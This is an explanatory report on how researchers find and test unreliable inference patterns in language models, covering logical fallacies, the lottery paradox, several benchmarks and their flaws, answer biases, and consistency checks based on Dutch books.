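# How unreliable inference patterns in language models are found and tested

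## What makes an inference pattern unreliable?

Much of the text that a large language model produces consists of conclusions, such as a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, the cause of a software fault from an error message, or a judgment about whether one claim follows from another. When a model makes the same kind of mistake across many topics and wordings, the cause may be the form of the argument rather than a missing fact, and one faulty pattern can then lead to errors in a whole class of answers. Logicians, psychologists and computer scientists all study such patterns. Most of their vocabulary comes from logic, where scholars have sorted good argument forms from bad ones since Aristotle.

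### Patterns, instances and counterexamples

An inference pattern is a form that many arguments share, and each argument of that form is an instance of it. One instance is "if Mary came to the wedding, then Sue came too; Sue did not come; therefore Mary did not come". Its pattern is "if p then q; not q; therefore not p", which logicians call modus tollens. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote instances of it about weddings, aliens on Mars, and made-up things with made-up properties such as "zargled". The conclusion follows in the nonsense instances too, because the argument depends only on the words "if" and "not".

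A pattern is valid when its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true. Modus tollens is valid for plain sentences like those about the wedding. If both premises were true and Mary had come after all, Sue would have been at the wedding according to the first premise and absent according to the second, which is impossible. A valid pattern can still lead to a false conclusion if one of its premises is false.

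Reversing the argument gives "If Mary came, Sue came; Sue came; therefore Mary came." This pattern, called affirming the consequent, is invalid. Sue might be the bride's sister and have come regardless, while Mary missed her train. This is a counterexample, which the Open Logic Project's *The scope of logic* explains as a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes another way to give one, which is to find an argument of the same form whose premises are clearly true and whose conclusion is clearly false. An example is "If Paris is in Italy, it is in Europe; it is in Europe; therefore it is in Italy."

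A single counterexample makes an inference pattern invalid, so no number of true conclusions can show that a pattern is valid. Affirming the consequent is invalid but often leads to a true conclusion. A doctor who reasons from a symptom to the disease that usually causes it will often be right, and the inference is reasonable if the doctor treats the conclusion as only likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes deductive arguments, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, whose premises only make it more likely or more reasonable. Whether an inference is bad therefore depends partly on how certain the reasoner claims the conclusion is.

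### When a conclusion is untenable

People often find a bad pattern by working backwards from a conclusion they cannot accept, and seldom by checking every case. There are three grounds for rejecting a conclusion, and each requires quite different evidence.

An inference pattern can be unreliable because its conclusion contradicts the premises or something else the reasoner accepts. Holliday and colleagues discuss the pattern that runs from "it must be p or q" to "it must be p, or it must be q". Someone may know that the keys must be in the car or in the house, but have no idea which. The pattern leads to the conclusion that either the keys must be in the car or they must be in the house. But the person also accepts that the keys might not be in the car and might not be in the house, which contradicts that conclusion wherever the keys actually are.

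An inference pattern can also be judged unreliable because it leads to a conclusion known to be false. For example, "if you strike this match, it will light" is true of an ordinary dry match. Adding a condition to the "if" part gives "if you soak this match in water and strike it, it will light", which anyone who has used matches knows is false. This judgment requires knowledge of the world, and the false conclusion counts against the pattern only if the premises are true.

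The remaining ground for calling a pattern unreliable is that people reject the inference on reflection. Yalcin (2012), in *A Counterexample to Modus Tollens*, describes an urn of 100 marbles: 30 big red ones, 10 big blue ones, 10 small red ones and 50 small blue ones. Someone draws a marble at random and hides it. If the marble is big, it is probably red, since 30 of the 40 big marbles are red. But it is not probably red, since only 40 of the 100 marbles are red. By modus tollens, the marble is not big. Nobody knows this conclusion to be false, and it is consistent with the story, with a 60% chance of being true. Still, a person who thinks it over will not accept it as established, because the premises don't rule out that one of the 40 big marbles was drawn.

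The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known explanation of why reflection should carry any weight against a rule of logic, which the encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* quotes. Goodman argued that rules and particular inferences justify one another. We amend a rule when it yields an inference we refuse to accept, and we drop an inference when it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. John Rawls later made a similar method, called reflective equilibrium, standard in ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls admitted only considered judgments, which people reach when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the result.

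Stich and Nisbett argue in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* that Goodman's test would count some patently invalid rules as "justified", and they cite experiments on human reasoning as evidence. This is a serious problem for grading a model by what people accept, because the grades will reflect people's mistakes. Of the three grounds, reflection most needs support from elsewhere, such as a worked case like the urn.

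### The lottery

The pattern "probably p; probably q; therefore probably p and q" can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Let "probably" mean "with a probability above one half", and suppose that exactly one of three lottery tickets wins, each with an equal chance. The first ticket probably loses and so does the second, since each loses with a probability of two thirds, but the probability that both lose is only one third.

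In a fair lottery with three tickets and one winner, each ticket loses with probability 2/3, so each will probably lose. Applying the pattern to the claims about tickets 1 and 2 gives "probably tickets 1 and 2 both lose". This is already wrong, because they both lose only if ticket 3 wins, which has probability 1/3. Applying the pattern again, to this conclusion and the claim about ticket 3, gives "probably all three lose". The probability of that is 0, because one ticket has to win, a fact the reasoner used to work out the premises.

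The example is a smaller version of one that the philosopher Henry Kyburg presented in 1959 and published in 1961, according to *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012). Kyburg used a million tickets, and in a lottery that large no single step looks wrong. Two given tickets both lose with probability 0.999998, and a thousand all lose with probability 0.999. The probability falls to one half only after 500,000 tickets, and it reaches 0 with the last one.

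Makinson works out how much each step can cost. Call the improbability of a claim 1 minus its probability. Then

improbability(p and q) = improbability(p) + improbability(q) − improbability(p or q),

so the improbability of the conclusion is never more than the sum of the improbabilities of the premises. For tickets 1 and 2 in the small lottery the sum is 1/3 + 1/3. There is nothing to subtract, since at least one of the two is certain to lose, and the improbability of the conclusion is 2/3. The lottery is thus the worst case that the arithmetic allows. Makinson calls conjunction a "lossy" rule, by analogy with image compression. It does little damage when the premises are close to certain and the reasoner uses it sparingly. Adding a condition, as with the soaked match, is much more dangerous, because one step can take a claim from near certainty to impossibility.

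Kyburg called the insistence on conjoining whatever one accepts "conjunctivitis". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) use the word for the "probably" pattern, one of thirteen they tested on 29 language models in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*.

Philosophers have argued about the lottery for decades, though mostly about a version that leaves out "probably" and asks what a person should simply believe. Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* presents it as a conflict between three principles: one may believe whatever is probable enough, one may believe the conjunction of any two things one may rationally believe, and one may not believe contradictions. Kyburg gave up or restricted the conjunction principle. Other philosophers decline to believe that any particular ticket will lose. Kyburg replied that such a strict standard would leave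 us with almost no beliefs about the world.

In 1965, Makinson published a related puzzle that he had found without knowing Kyburg's work. Suppose a writer believes every statement in their long book, but also believes, and admits in the preface, that at least one of them is mistaken. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet the writer seems reasonable. If so, an inconsistency somewhere in a very large set of beliefs is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than an inconsistency between two or three. The "probably" pattern is still unreliable, because its premises and conclusion are claims about probability and the three tickets are a counterexample.

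### Single errors and patterns of error

Holliday and colleagues asked models whether "Alex did not finish the race" follows from two premises in an instance of modus tollens. GPT-4 answered yes, but Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered no. This is a failure case, a single input on which the model's answer is wrong. By itself it shows very little, because the wording may have caused the error, or the model might have answered correctly on a second run.

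A failure pattern is a set of failure cases that share one kind of error. If the model also answers "no" when the argument is about robots or nonsense words, and when the premises come in the opposite order, then modus tollens is probably the common factor. But a model with an answer bias towards "no" would fail the same questions, and would also answer "no" to arguments of every other form. Its errors would form a failure pattern, but they would not be evidence of a problem with modus tollens. A researcher has to rule out such explanations before concluding that a model has an inference habit, which is a stable tendency to draw or refuse inferences of one pattern.

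Any pattern with a counterexample is strictly invalid, but some invalid patterns are usually safe and fail only in a known range of cases. Affirming the consequent is not one of these, because nothing in its form indicates when its conclusion will be true. Modus tollens can fail when the "then" part of the conditional contains a word like "probably", though some logicians deny that these are real failures. Yalcin grants that the inference goes through if we delete "probably" from the argument about the marble: if the marble is big, it is red; it is not red; so it is not big. Inferring that a conjunction is probable because each of its claims is probable is risky for middling probabilities and long chains.

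Almost any sample of questions will expose a habit of affirming the consequent. A usually safe pattern, such as modus tollens, is harder to test because it can give correct answers to thousands of ordinary questions and fail only on a few kinds. A tester has to know which kinds those are and test them specifically. The fix differs too, since a model that stopped using modus tollens altogether would lose far more good conclusions than bad ones.

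### How language models produce an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model learns these probabilities from a very large body of writing. This procedure, called next-token prediction, has no separate step for checking whether a conclusion follows. A model may therefore learn a form of argument because it is common in human writing, whether or not it is valid.

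A base model has had only this training. If a researcher gives it a logic question, it may continue with another question, as an exam paper would. Developers turn base models into instruction-trained ones by training them further on examples of good replies and, often, on people's ratings of their answers. This extra training can change how likely a model is to answer yes or no, so a result from one kind of model may not hold for the other.

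Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each new token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own, so the written steps can change the answer. On the basic patterns in the test by Holliday and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus, since replaced by newer models, went from 74% correct to nearly 90% when prompted to reason first. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained specifically to write long chains of thought. Hasan and colleagues switched off this reasoning wherever a model allowed it, and their figures are for direct answers only.

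Temperature controls how randomly a model's tokens are chosen. At temperature 1 the program picks tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45. At temperature 0 it will answer "yes" every time and seem certain, but at temperature 1 it will answer "no" in about 45 runs out of 100. Holliday and colleagues used both settings, and at temperature 1 they asked most models the same question up to 20 times.

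### Inference patterns among other reasoning failures

Research on unreliable inference patterns is part of the wider study of reasoning failures. In their February 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman define a reasoning failure as any response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, relevance to the context or factual correctness. They classify each failure in two ways.

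The first classification is by type of reasoning. Embodied reasoning deals with physical surroundings, as when a robot plans how to move an object. Non-embodied reasoning is either informal, which covers intuitive and social judgment, or formal, which covers logic, mathematics and computer code. The second classification is by type of failure. Fundamental failures come from a model's design or training and affect many kinds of tasks. Application-specific limitations are specific to one domain, such as working out what another person believes. Robustness issues appear when a model's answer changes after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question.

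The survey covers inference patterns mainly under formal reasoning, in its discussion of logic in natural language. It describes the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" in training often cannot supply "B is A". When "is" expresses identity, the reversal is valid, so the model is failing to draw a valid inference. Developers have tried to fix this by training models on reversed sentences. This seems to call for some care, because inferring "if q then p" from "if p then q" is also a reversal, but an invalid one. The same part of the survey covers failures to combine two facts that a model can handle separately. It also covers studies of particular logical forms, such as syllogisms, which are the closest to the subject of this report.

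Song and colleagues place a smaller share of the relevant work under informal reasoning, among the cognitive biases. They report that models do worse with abstract or unfamiliar subject matter and can give different answers to two logically equivalent wordings of a question. They class these biases as fundamental failures that also show up as robustness issues, so their types of failure overlap. Because of this overlap, researchers should be careful when ascribing a habit to a model. If a model's judgment of a modus tollens argument changes whenever the names in it change, the model is failing, but the instability is evidence against a settled habit of rejecting modus tollens.

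## How is a model tested on one inference pattern?

To find out whether a model responds consistently to one inference pattern, a tester asks it about many instances of the pattern and varies everything that shouldn't affect the answer. Holliday and colleagues did this in 2024 with 29 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B to small ones such as Mistral 7B. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores don't describe current models. Later tests have kept much of the design while fixing some of its weaknesses.

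### Writing the questions

For each pattern, Holliday and colleagues first wrote one instance by hand. For modus tollens, it was the argument about Mary and Sue at the wedding. They asked the model whether we can infer from the two premises that Mary was not there, and told it to answer only "yes" or "no". They then produced 19 more instances with the help of other language models, mostly Claude 2, and corrected them by hand. If a model gets the wedding question wrong and the other 19 right, the problem is probably with that question and not with modus tollens.

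All 20 answers could still come from knowledge of the world. A model might accept "if a trout is a whale, it is a mammal; a trout is not a mammal; so a trout is not a whale" only because it has learned that trout are not whales. To rule this out, Holliday and colleagues wrote 20 more instances with made-up words such as "zargled", which no model has learned any facts about.

For patterns with two premises, they also swapped the order of the premises in both the ordinary and the nonsense instances, which gave four sets of 20 questions for modus tollens. The swap helps detect a model that recognises an argument only in its textbook order or relies mostly on whichever premise comes last.

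They also tested the wording of the question by replacing "infer" with "deduce", "conclude" and similar words in questions about affirming the consequent. This made little difference. Asking whether the form of argument was "logically valid" had a larger effect. Some models accepted fewer fallacies, but some also accepted fewer valid arguments, as one would expect if the phrase simply made those models more likely to answer no.

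Across all the patterns, the rate of "yes" answers to instances with nonsense words had a correlation of 0.85 with the rate for ordinary instances. Holliday and colleagues took this as a sign that 20 instances were enough. But a correlation cannot show that content made no difference, because it would still be perfect if every model's rate of "yes" answers were ten points lower for nonsense instances.

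Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, directly measured how content affects accuracy. They tested five models on arguments about obligation and permission, and on matching arguments about certainty and possibility. The content was nonsense, agreed with common sense ("It is not obligatory to eat breakfast") or went against it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"). On one-premise arguments about obligation and permission, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when the content agreed with common sense, 87% when it was nonsense and 72% when it went against common sense. A test with only ordinary and nonsense instances, like the one from 2024, misses the hardest of these cases. Phi-4, a smaller open model, showed a different pattern and did best on content that went against common sense.

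The word "not" can also affect the answers. Ozeki and colleagues found that, on two-premise arguments, GPT-4o did well at accepting modus ponens ("if p then q; p; therefore q") and rejecting affirming the consequent. It did worse at accepting modus tollens and rejecting denying the antecedent ("if p then q; not p; therefore not q"). Modus tollens is valid and denying the antecedent is not, but both have a "not" in a premise and in the conclusion.

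The larger test in *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) controls for part of this. It has 10,720 items built from the same four patterns, and half of the "if" sentences end in a negation, as in "if it is A, then it is not B". There are 2,680 valid and 2,680 invalid arguments with that negation, and the same numbers without it, so a model that answered according to whether the "if" sentence contained a "not" would get exactly half of the items right.

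### Recording the answers

Holliday and colleagues asked a model the same question up to 20 times at temperature 1 to see how often it answered yes. They stopped after ten identical answers in a row, or five for the more expensive models.

This rule makes models look slightly more consistent than they are. A model that answers yes with probability 0.9 will start with ten yeses in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and will then be recorded as always answering yes. With five in a row, the figure is about 59%. The distortion hardly matters for finding which answer a model favors, but it would matter in a study of how confident models are. For OpenAI's models, Holliday and colleagues could compare the recorded rates with the probabilities the models assigned to "yes" and "no", and the two agreed closely.

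### Two errors that almost every model made

The main scores cover eleven patterns whose status is uncontroversial, five valid and six invalid. When the models answered directly, none scored above 90%. Llama 3.1 405B scored highest, with 89.5%, and Code Llama 13B lowest, with 45.3%, slightly worse than guessing. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt made no reliable difference. Asking the models to reason step by step helped much more, raising Mistral 7B from 49% to 70%. Even then, only GPT-4 Turbo (91.5%) and Llama 3.1 405B (90.5%) scored above 90%.

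Almost all the models, including the best ones, accepted two of the invalid patterns. One is the inference from "it must be p or q" to "it must be p, or it must be q". The other is the inference from "it might be p, and it might be q" to "it might be both p and q".

The first pattern fails for the keys that must be in the car or in the house, and the second fails for a tossed coin under a cup. On the standard account, "must" means true in every possibility that the evidence leaves open, and "might" means true in at least one. The coin has two possibilities, heads and tails, so it might be heads and it might be tails, but it can't be both.

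The models could generally infer "it is not the case that Mary must have been there" from "Mary might not have been there", and the other way round. Their two errors closely resemble these valid patterns, but with "and" and "or" swapped: if it must be p *and* q, then it must be p and it must be q; if it might be p *or* q, then it might be p or it might be q. One guess is that the models learned to move "must" and "might" around without distinguishing "and" from "or", which would produce exactly these errors.

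A model can have a high average score despite errors like these. The two patterns make up roughly an eighth of the questions, so a model that got all of those wrong and everything else right would still score about 87%. Holliday and colleagues also reported contradictory judgments across related patterns and results on conditionals whose logic philosophers dispute, but the case against these two patterns doesn't depend on those findings.

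### Models that mostly say yes, or mostly say no

The correct answer was "yes" for about half of the uncontroversial questions from 2024, so a model that answered "yes" to every question would have scored about 50%, the same as random guessing. On any one pattern, it would have scored either 100% or 0%.

Hasan and colleagues designed their July 2026 test to expose such answer biases. It has 14,320 prompts from 15 templates, which cover ten valid and three invalid patterns with "probably", "might" and "must". They tested 29 models, most of them open.

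Every question has a plain form and a negated form. One prompt states that Savir is probably going to be at a party. The plain form asks whether it is *true* that Savir might be there, and the negated form asks whether it is *false*. Negating a question reverses the answer that Hasan and colleagues count as correct. This gives four groups of questions, two with "yes" as the correct answer and two with "no". They average a model's accuracy over the two "yes" groups, do the same for the two "no" groups, and call the lower figure the competence floor:

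floor = min(accuracy where "yes" is correct, accuracy where "no" is correct)

A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, one that guesses at random has 0.5, and a perfect reasoner would have 1. The table shows six of the 29 models, with the correct answer for each group in brackets. The last column is the floor for the plain questions alone, the lower of the two plain scores.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Valid, plain (yes) | Valid, negated (no) | Invalid, plain (no) | Invalid, negated (yes) | Floor | Floor, plain only |
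|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.818 | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.980 | 0.372 | 0.675 | 0.977 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.648 | 0.913 | 0.470 | 0.712 | 0.334 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.762 | 0.870 | 0.248 | 0.570 | 0.870 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.463 | 0.445 | 0.435 | 0.504 | 0.544 | 0.469 | 0.445 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.656 | 0.671 | 0.710 | 0.887 | 0.239 | 0.455 | 0.671 |
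| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.548 | 0.997 | 0.160 | 0.030 | 0.878 | 0.095 | 0.030 |

Qwen3 0.6B is the clearest example of why the floor is useful. It answered "yes" to almost everything, but its overall accuracy of 54.8% could be mistaken for weak reasoning. Where "no" was correct, its accuracy was (0.160 + 0.030) / 2 = 0.095. Llama 3.1 8B had hardly any bias, and its floor is below 0.5 because its accuracy was close to chance in all four groups. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 3 27B differ by less than a percentage point in overall accuracy, but GPT-5.4-mini leaned towards "no" and has a much lower floor.

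Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, and the highest was Gemma 4 31B's, at 0.675. In three of the four families that Hasan and colleagues compared by size, larger models tended to have less bias, though the decrease was never perfectly steady. In the fourth, DeepSeek-R1, larger models tended to have more. Changing the people's names or the social occasion usually made little difference. The gap between a model's best and worst occasion averaged 3.4 points.

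An answer bias makes results on a single pattern easy to misread. Qwen3 4B always rejected the invalid pattern from the lottery example, "probably p; probably q; therefore probably p and q", but it also rejected more than half of the valid inferences in the plain questions. GPT-5.4-mini rejected the invalid pattern about 95% of the time, but when told that Savir and Ashwin would probably both be at the party, it agreed only 23% of the time that Savir would probably be there. Gemma 4 31B rejected the invalid pattern and accepted this valid one every time, which is much better evidence that it can tell them apart.

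How often some models rejected this pattern depended heavily on the subject matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it 96% of the time when the premises were about two people at one party, and 56% of the time when they were about one person who would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. Qwen3 14B's rejection rate fell from 100% to 4%. Anyone who gives a presentation at an event also attends it, so if the presentation is probable, doing both is just as probable. A model that accepted the second version may therefore have been using ordinary knowledge sensibly, although Hasan and colleagues treat the two versions as the same inference in different words.

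### Faults in the questions and the answer key

One of the negated wordings, "Does it not follow that ...?", is ambiguous. Taken literally, "yes" means that the conclusion does not follow. But people also ask such questions to invite agreement, in which case "yes" means that it does follow. Across all models, accuracy was 29.2% on this wording, while it ranged from 48.8% to 58.4% on the other four negated wordings.

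Hasan and colleagues raised this ambiguity themselves and tested it by comparing "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 78.1% to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Because the models could only answer yes or no, counting the opposite answers as correct changes the low scores to 82.5% and 79.2%, close to the same models' scores with the clear wording. The models probably took the question as an invitation to agree, and judged the inference about as well as before.

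The negated questions about invalid patterns have a less obvious problem. If we know only that Savir might be at the party, we cannot conclude that Savir will probably be there, but we cannot rule it out either, because Savir may be almost certain to go. We therefore have no grounds for answering yes to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?", but Hasan and colleagues count "yes" as correct.

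Three of their five wordings have this problem because they ask about the conclusion itself rather than whether it follows. Gemma 4 31B scored between 85% and 88% on those three, and 100% on "Is it valid to conclude that ...?", which does not have the problem.

Hasan and colleagues checked their results by dropping the negated questions, which removes both difficulties. The number of models that passed 0.5 rose only from 9 to 10, so the answer bias of the weak models is real. The change is large for strong models, with Claude Opus 4.7 going from 0.570 to 0.870 and Gemma 4 31B from 0.675 to 0.977. The negated questions seem to be the main reason the published floors make these two models look only a little better than guessing.

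There are also mistakes in how Hasan and colleagues write down some of their valid patterns. They print "chancy modus tollens" as "probably, if p then q; probably not q; therefore probably not p". In that form it is invalid. Suppose that

P(p and not q) = 0.4, P(p and q) = 0.4, P(neither) = 0.2.

As logicians' material conditional, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false or q is true. Its probability is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the probability of "not q" is also 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Both premises hold, but "not p" has a probability of only 0.2. The same numbers are a counterexample to another printed pattern, from "probably, if p then q" to "q is at least as likely as p", since p has probability 0.8 and q only 0.4.

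Holliday and colleagues point out that most philosophers and linguists reject the material reading of "if". But chancy modus tollens also fails if we take "probably, if p then q" to mean that q is probable given p. If we change the three probabilities to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, the probability of q given p is 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53 and the probability of "not q" is 0.55, but the probability of "not p" is only 0.15.

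This objection doesn't apply to the prompts themselves, because their conditional has no "probably": if Savir is going to be at the party, then Ashwin is too. Since p can't be true without q, "not p" is at least as probable as "not q", and the conclusion follows.

The definition of "probably" as a probability of *at least* 0.5 should also be changed to more than 0.5. As it stands, a fair coin will probably land heads and will probably land tails, so the supposedly valid step from "probably p" to "not probably not p" fails. None of these errors explains the low floors. When Hasan and colleagues kept only the seven patterns that are hardest to dispute, which include none of the ones just criticised, 10 of the 29 models passed 0.5.

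The 2025 test of normative reasoning has a similar weakness. Most of its models did badly on inferring permission from obligation, which is valid in the standard logic of obligation. In one example, the premise is "You must take care of your health" and the conclusion is "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected the inference on the grounds that an obligation does not leave the matter open. Ozeki and colleagues count this as an error, though they trace it to the phrase "can choose to". Many English speakers would surely agree with GPT-4o. A test of whether models can infer permission from obligation should use "may" in the conclusion instead.

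### Letting the model reason first

Even with a perfect answer key, the July 2026 scores would cover only direct answers. In *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, Andrieu and Sileo (2026) measured how much difference this can make on problems about necessity and possibility. Each problem comes with a rule about possible worlds, for instance that objects cannot disappear from one world to the next. Andrieu and Sileo present the same premises and conclusion under two different rules, chosen so that the conclusion follows under only one of them. A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly. A model that ignores the rule scores 0%, and random answers score 25% on average.

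On the main set of 160 pairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4% with direct answers and 88.1% with reasoning on, using the same prompts. Two GPT-5.6 models scored 21% and 25% with direct answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65%. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash did the main set both ways, and these problems are more technical than questions about who will probably be at a party, so the jump may be a different size for other models or for questions like those. Still, a low score with direct answers can be a very poor guide to how a model does with reasoning on.

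Prompting older models to reason first helped less reliably. In a test by Ozeki and colleagues, it raised GPT-4o's score on two-premise arguments about obligations from 78% to 86%, but lowered Phi-4's score on the matching arguments about certainty from 75% to 66%. Mistakes in the written steps often caused the wrong answers.

A yes-or-no test also counts a right answer as correct when the justification is bad. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5 on syllogisms, two-premise arguments with words such as "all" and "some". When long strings of random symbols replaced ordinary nouns, GPT-5 judged every argument correctly but gave wrong explanations for 25 of them.

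The errors that models made with plain conditionals in 2024 have largely disappeared, at least when models reason first. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, found that four open reasoning models made no mistakes on modus ponens or modus tollens, or in rejecting the step from "it must be p or q" to "it must be p". This is good evidence that reasoning models handle "must" better than the 2024 models did, but it isn't quite conclusive. The older models wrongly accepted a weaker conclusion, "it must be p, or it must be q", and a model could reject the stronger conclusion but still accept the weaker one.

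The strongest models make few mistakes overall. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of language models' reliability, with 97.8% at its highest reasoning setting and 94.9% at its lowest. But there seem to be no published results for it, or for Claude Fable 5.2, on either of the two patterns that almost every model got wrong in 2024. For one of these patterns, "it might be p, and it might be q; therefore it might be both", even the open reasoning models have no published score, so nobody has yet shown that models have stopped making this error.

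## Can bad inferences be found without an answer key?

A tester can find some bad inferences without an answer key by comparing a model's answers with one another. If a model answers that Mary was at the wedding and also that she wasn't, the tester can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing anything about the wedding. A test that looks for sets of answers that cannot all be right is called a consistency check. It is most useful where the answer key is doubtful, as it was for some of the negated questions about "probably", or where nobody has the answer yet, as with a forecast.

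### Three judgments that cannot all be right

In 2024, Holliday and colleagues found contradictions of this kind in judgments about "must" and "might". The models generally accepted the step from "might not q" to "not must q". Many also accepted a version of modus tollens with "must" ("if p then must q; not must q; therefore not p"). An example is "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue must have been there; it is not the case that Sue must have been there; therefore Mary was not there." Yet many of the models that accepted this argument rejected it when the second premise was "Sue might not have been there".

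A model that accepts the first two patterns is committed to the third, as four lines show:

1. If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue must have been there. (premise)
2. Sue might not have been there. (premise)
3. So it is not the case that Sue must have been there. (from 2, by the first accepted pattern)
4. So Mary was not there. (from 1 and 3, by the second accepted pattern)

Lines 1 and 2 are the premises of the argument that the models rejected, and line 4 is its conclusion. Whether a model takes "must" to be about evidence or obligation doesn't matter, as long as it interprets the word consistently.

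Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralized from modus tollens. "It is not the case that Sue must have been there" is the plain negation of "Sue must have been there", so the accepted argument has the outward form of modus tollens. When the argument instead used "Sue might not have been there", which means the same but doesn't fit that form, the models judged it as most people would.

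The four lines don't show which judgment is the mistake, so we need another argument. Suppose we know that Fido the dog is either inside or outside, but not which. If he is not inside, then he must be outside. But he might be inside, so it is not the case that he must be outside. By the pattern that the models accepted, it follows that Fido is inside, even though we don't know where he is.

We can run the same argument with the two places swapped. If Fido is not outside, he must be inside; it is not the case that he must be inside; therefore he is outside. Not knowing where Fido is would then let us prove that he is both inside and outside, which can't be true. The pattern with "not must" is to blame, because the argument doesn't use the other step, from "might not" to "not must".

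Philosophers still disagree about how to describe the failure. Some say the pattern is invalid, while others say "must" changes meaning between the premises, so the argument only looks like modus tollens. On either view, applying the pattern to the English sentences as they stand leads to a contradiction.

The models had answered each question in a separate conversation, so they could not see their other answers. Holliday and colleagues then retested the leading models with three related questions in one context window, the text a model can see when it answers. The retest used "either/or" in place of "if". One argument ran: either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden; it is not the case that he must be in the garden; therefore he is inside. Another changed the second premise to "he might not be in the garden", and the third question was whether "not must" follows from "might not".

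The answers still contradicted one another much of the time, and the rate depended heavily on which of the six possible orders the questions came in. This order dependence makes the contradictions weaker evidence of an inference habit. A model with a stable way of judging the three patterns would give the same answers in any order, so some of these models probably had no stable way of judging them. Testing only one order could also make a model look far more or far less consistent than it is.

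### Contradictions as losing bets

A tester can detect only outright contradictions in yes-or-no answers, but probabilities allow a finer check. Suppose a model gives a claim A a probability of 0.60 and "not A" a probability of 0.55. We can treat each number as the price at which the model would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. A bettor sells the model both bets for 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.15 whatever happens. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor could make a sure profit by buying both bets instead.

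Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that a bettor can construct one if and only if the probabilities break the laws of probability. The bettor doesn't need to know whether A is true, so the method works without an answer key.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) measures how bad a contradiction is by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee with one unit of bets in total. In the example, the bettor places half a bet on each claim and is sure to make 0.075. Lowering both probabilities by that same amount, to 0.525 and 0.475, is the smallest correction that makes them add up to 1. The worst possible score for a claim and its negation is 0.5, when a model is certain that both are true or that both are false. Checking a large set of claims for every losing combination is computationally very hard, so testers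 usually check two or three related claims at a time.

Forecasts suit this method well because the true answers may be years away. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 questions they had generated from news articles. The training rewarded correct predictions and realistic probabilities. They then applied ten consistency checks devised by Paleka and colleagues to forecasts about events up to 2028. One check compares the probability that an event will happen with the probability that it won't. Another tests whether a consequence of an event is given at least as high a probability as the event itself.

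After training, violations on the betting measure fell by 15% overall, including drops of 75% on the check for "and" and 67% on the check for consequences, although the training did not reward consistency. But on negation, the simplest of the ten relations, violations rose by 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text reports an overall improvement of 44%, which the appendix does not support.

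Dragonevskiy tested four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters by asking about the same claims in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. Within a single format, every model's median profit was below 0.025, and Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to treat anything under 0.05 as too small to matter. But these medians did not reflect a serious problem with negation. In the Russian format, the smallest model's median profit for a claim and its negation was 0.47, close to the worst possible score.

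Answers in the two formats also contradicted each other. A bettor who bought a claim at its lower price and sold it at its higher one would have made a sure profit averaging 0.15 per unit against the smallest model, 0.02 against the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 0.06 against the largest. The largest model's contradictions were concentrated in a few subjects. The median profit against it was nearly zero for capital cities, but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. On the mountain and river questions, it often gave a claim a probability near 1 in one format and near 0 in the other.

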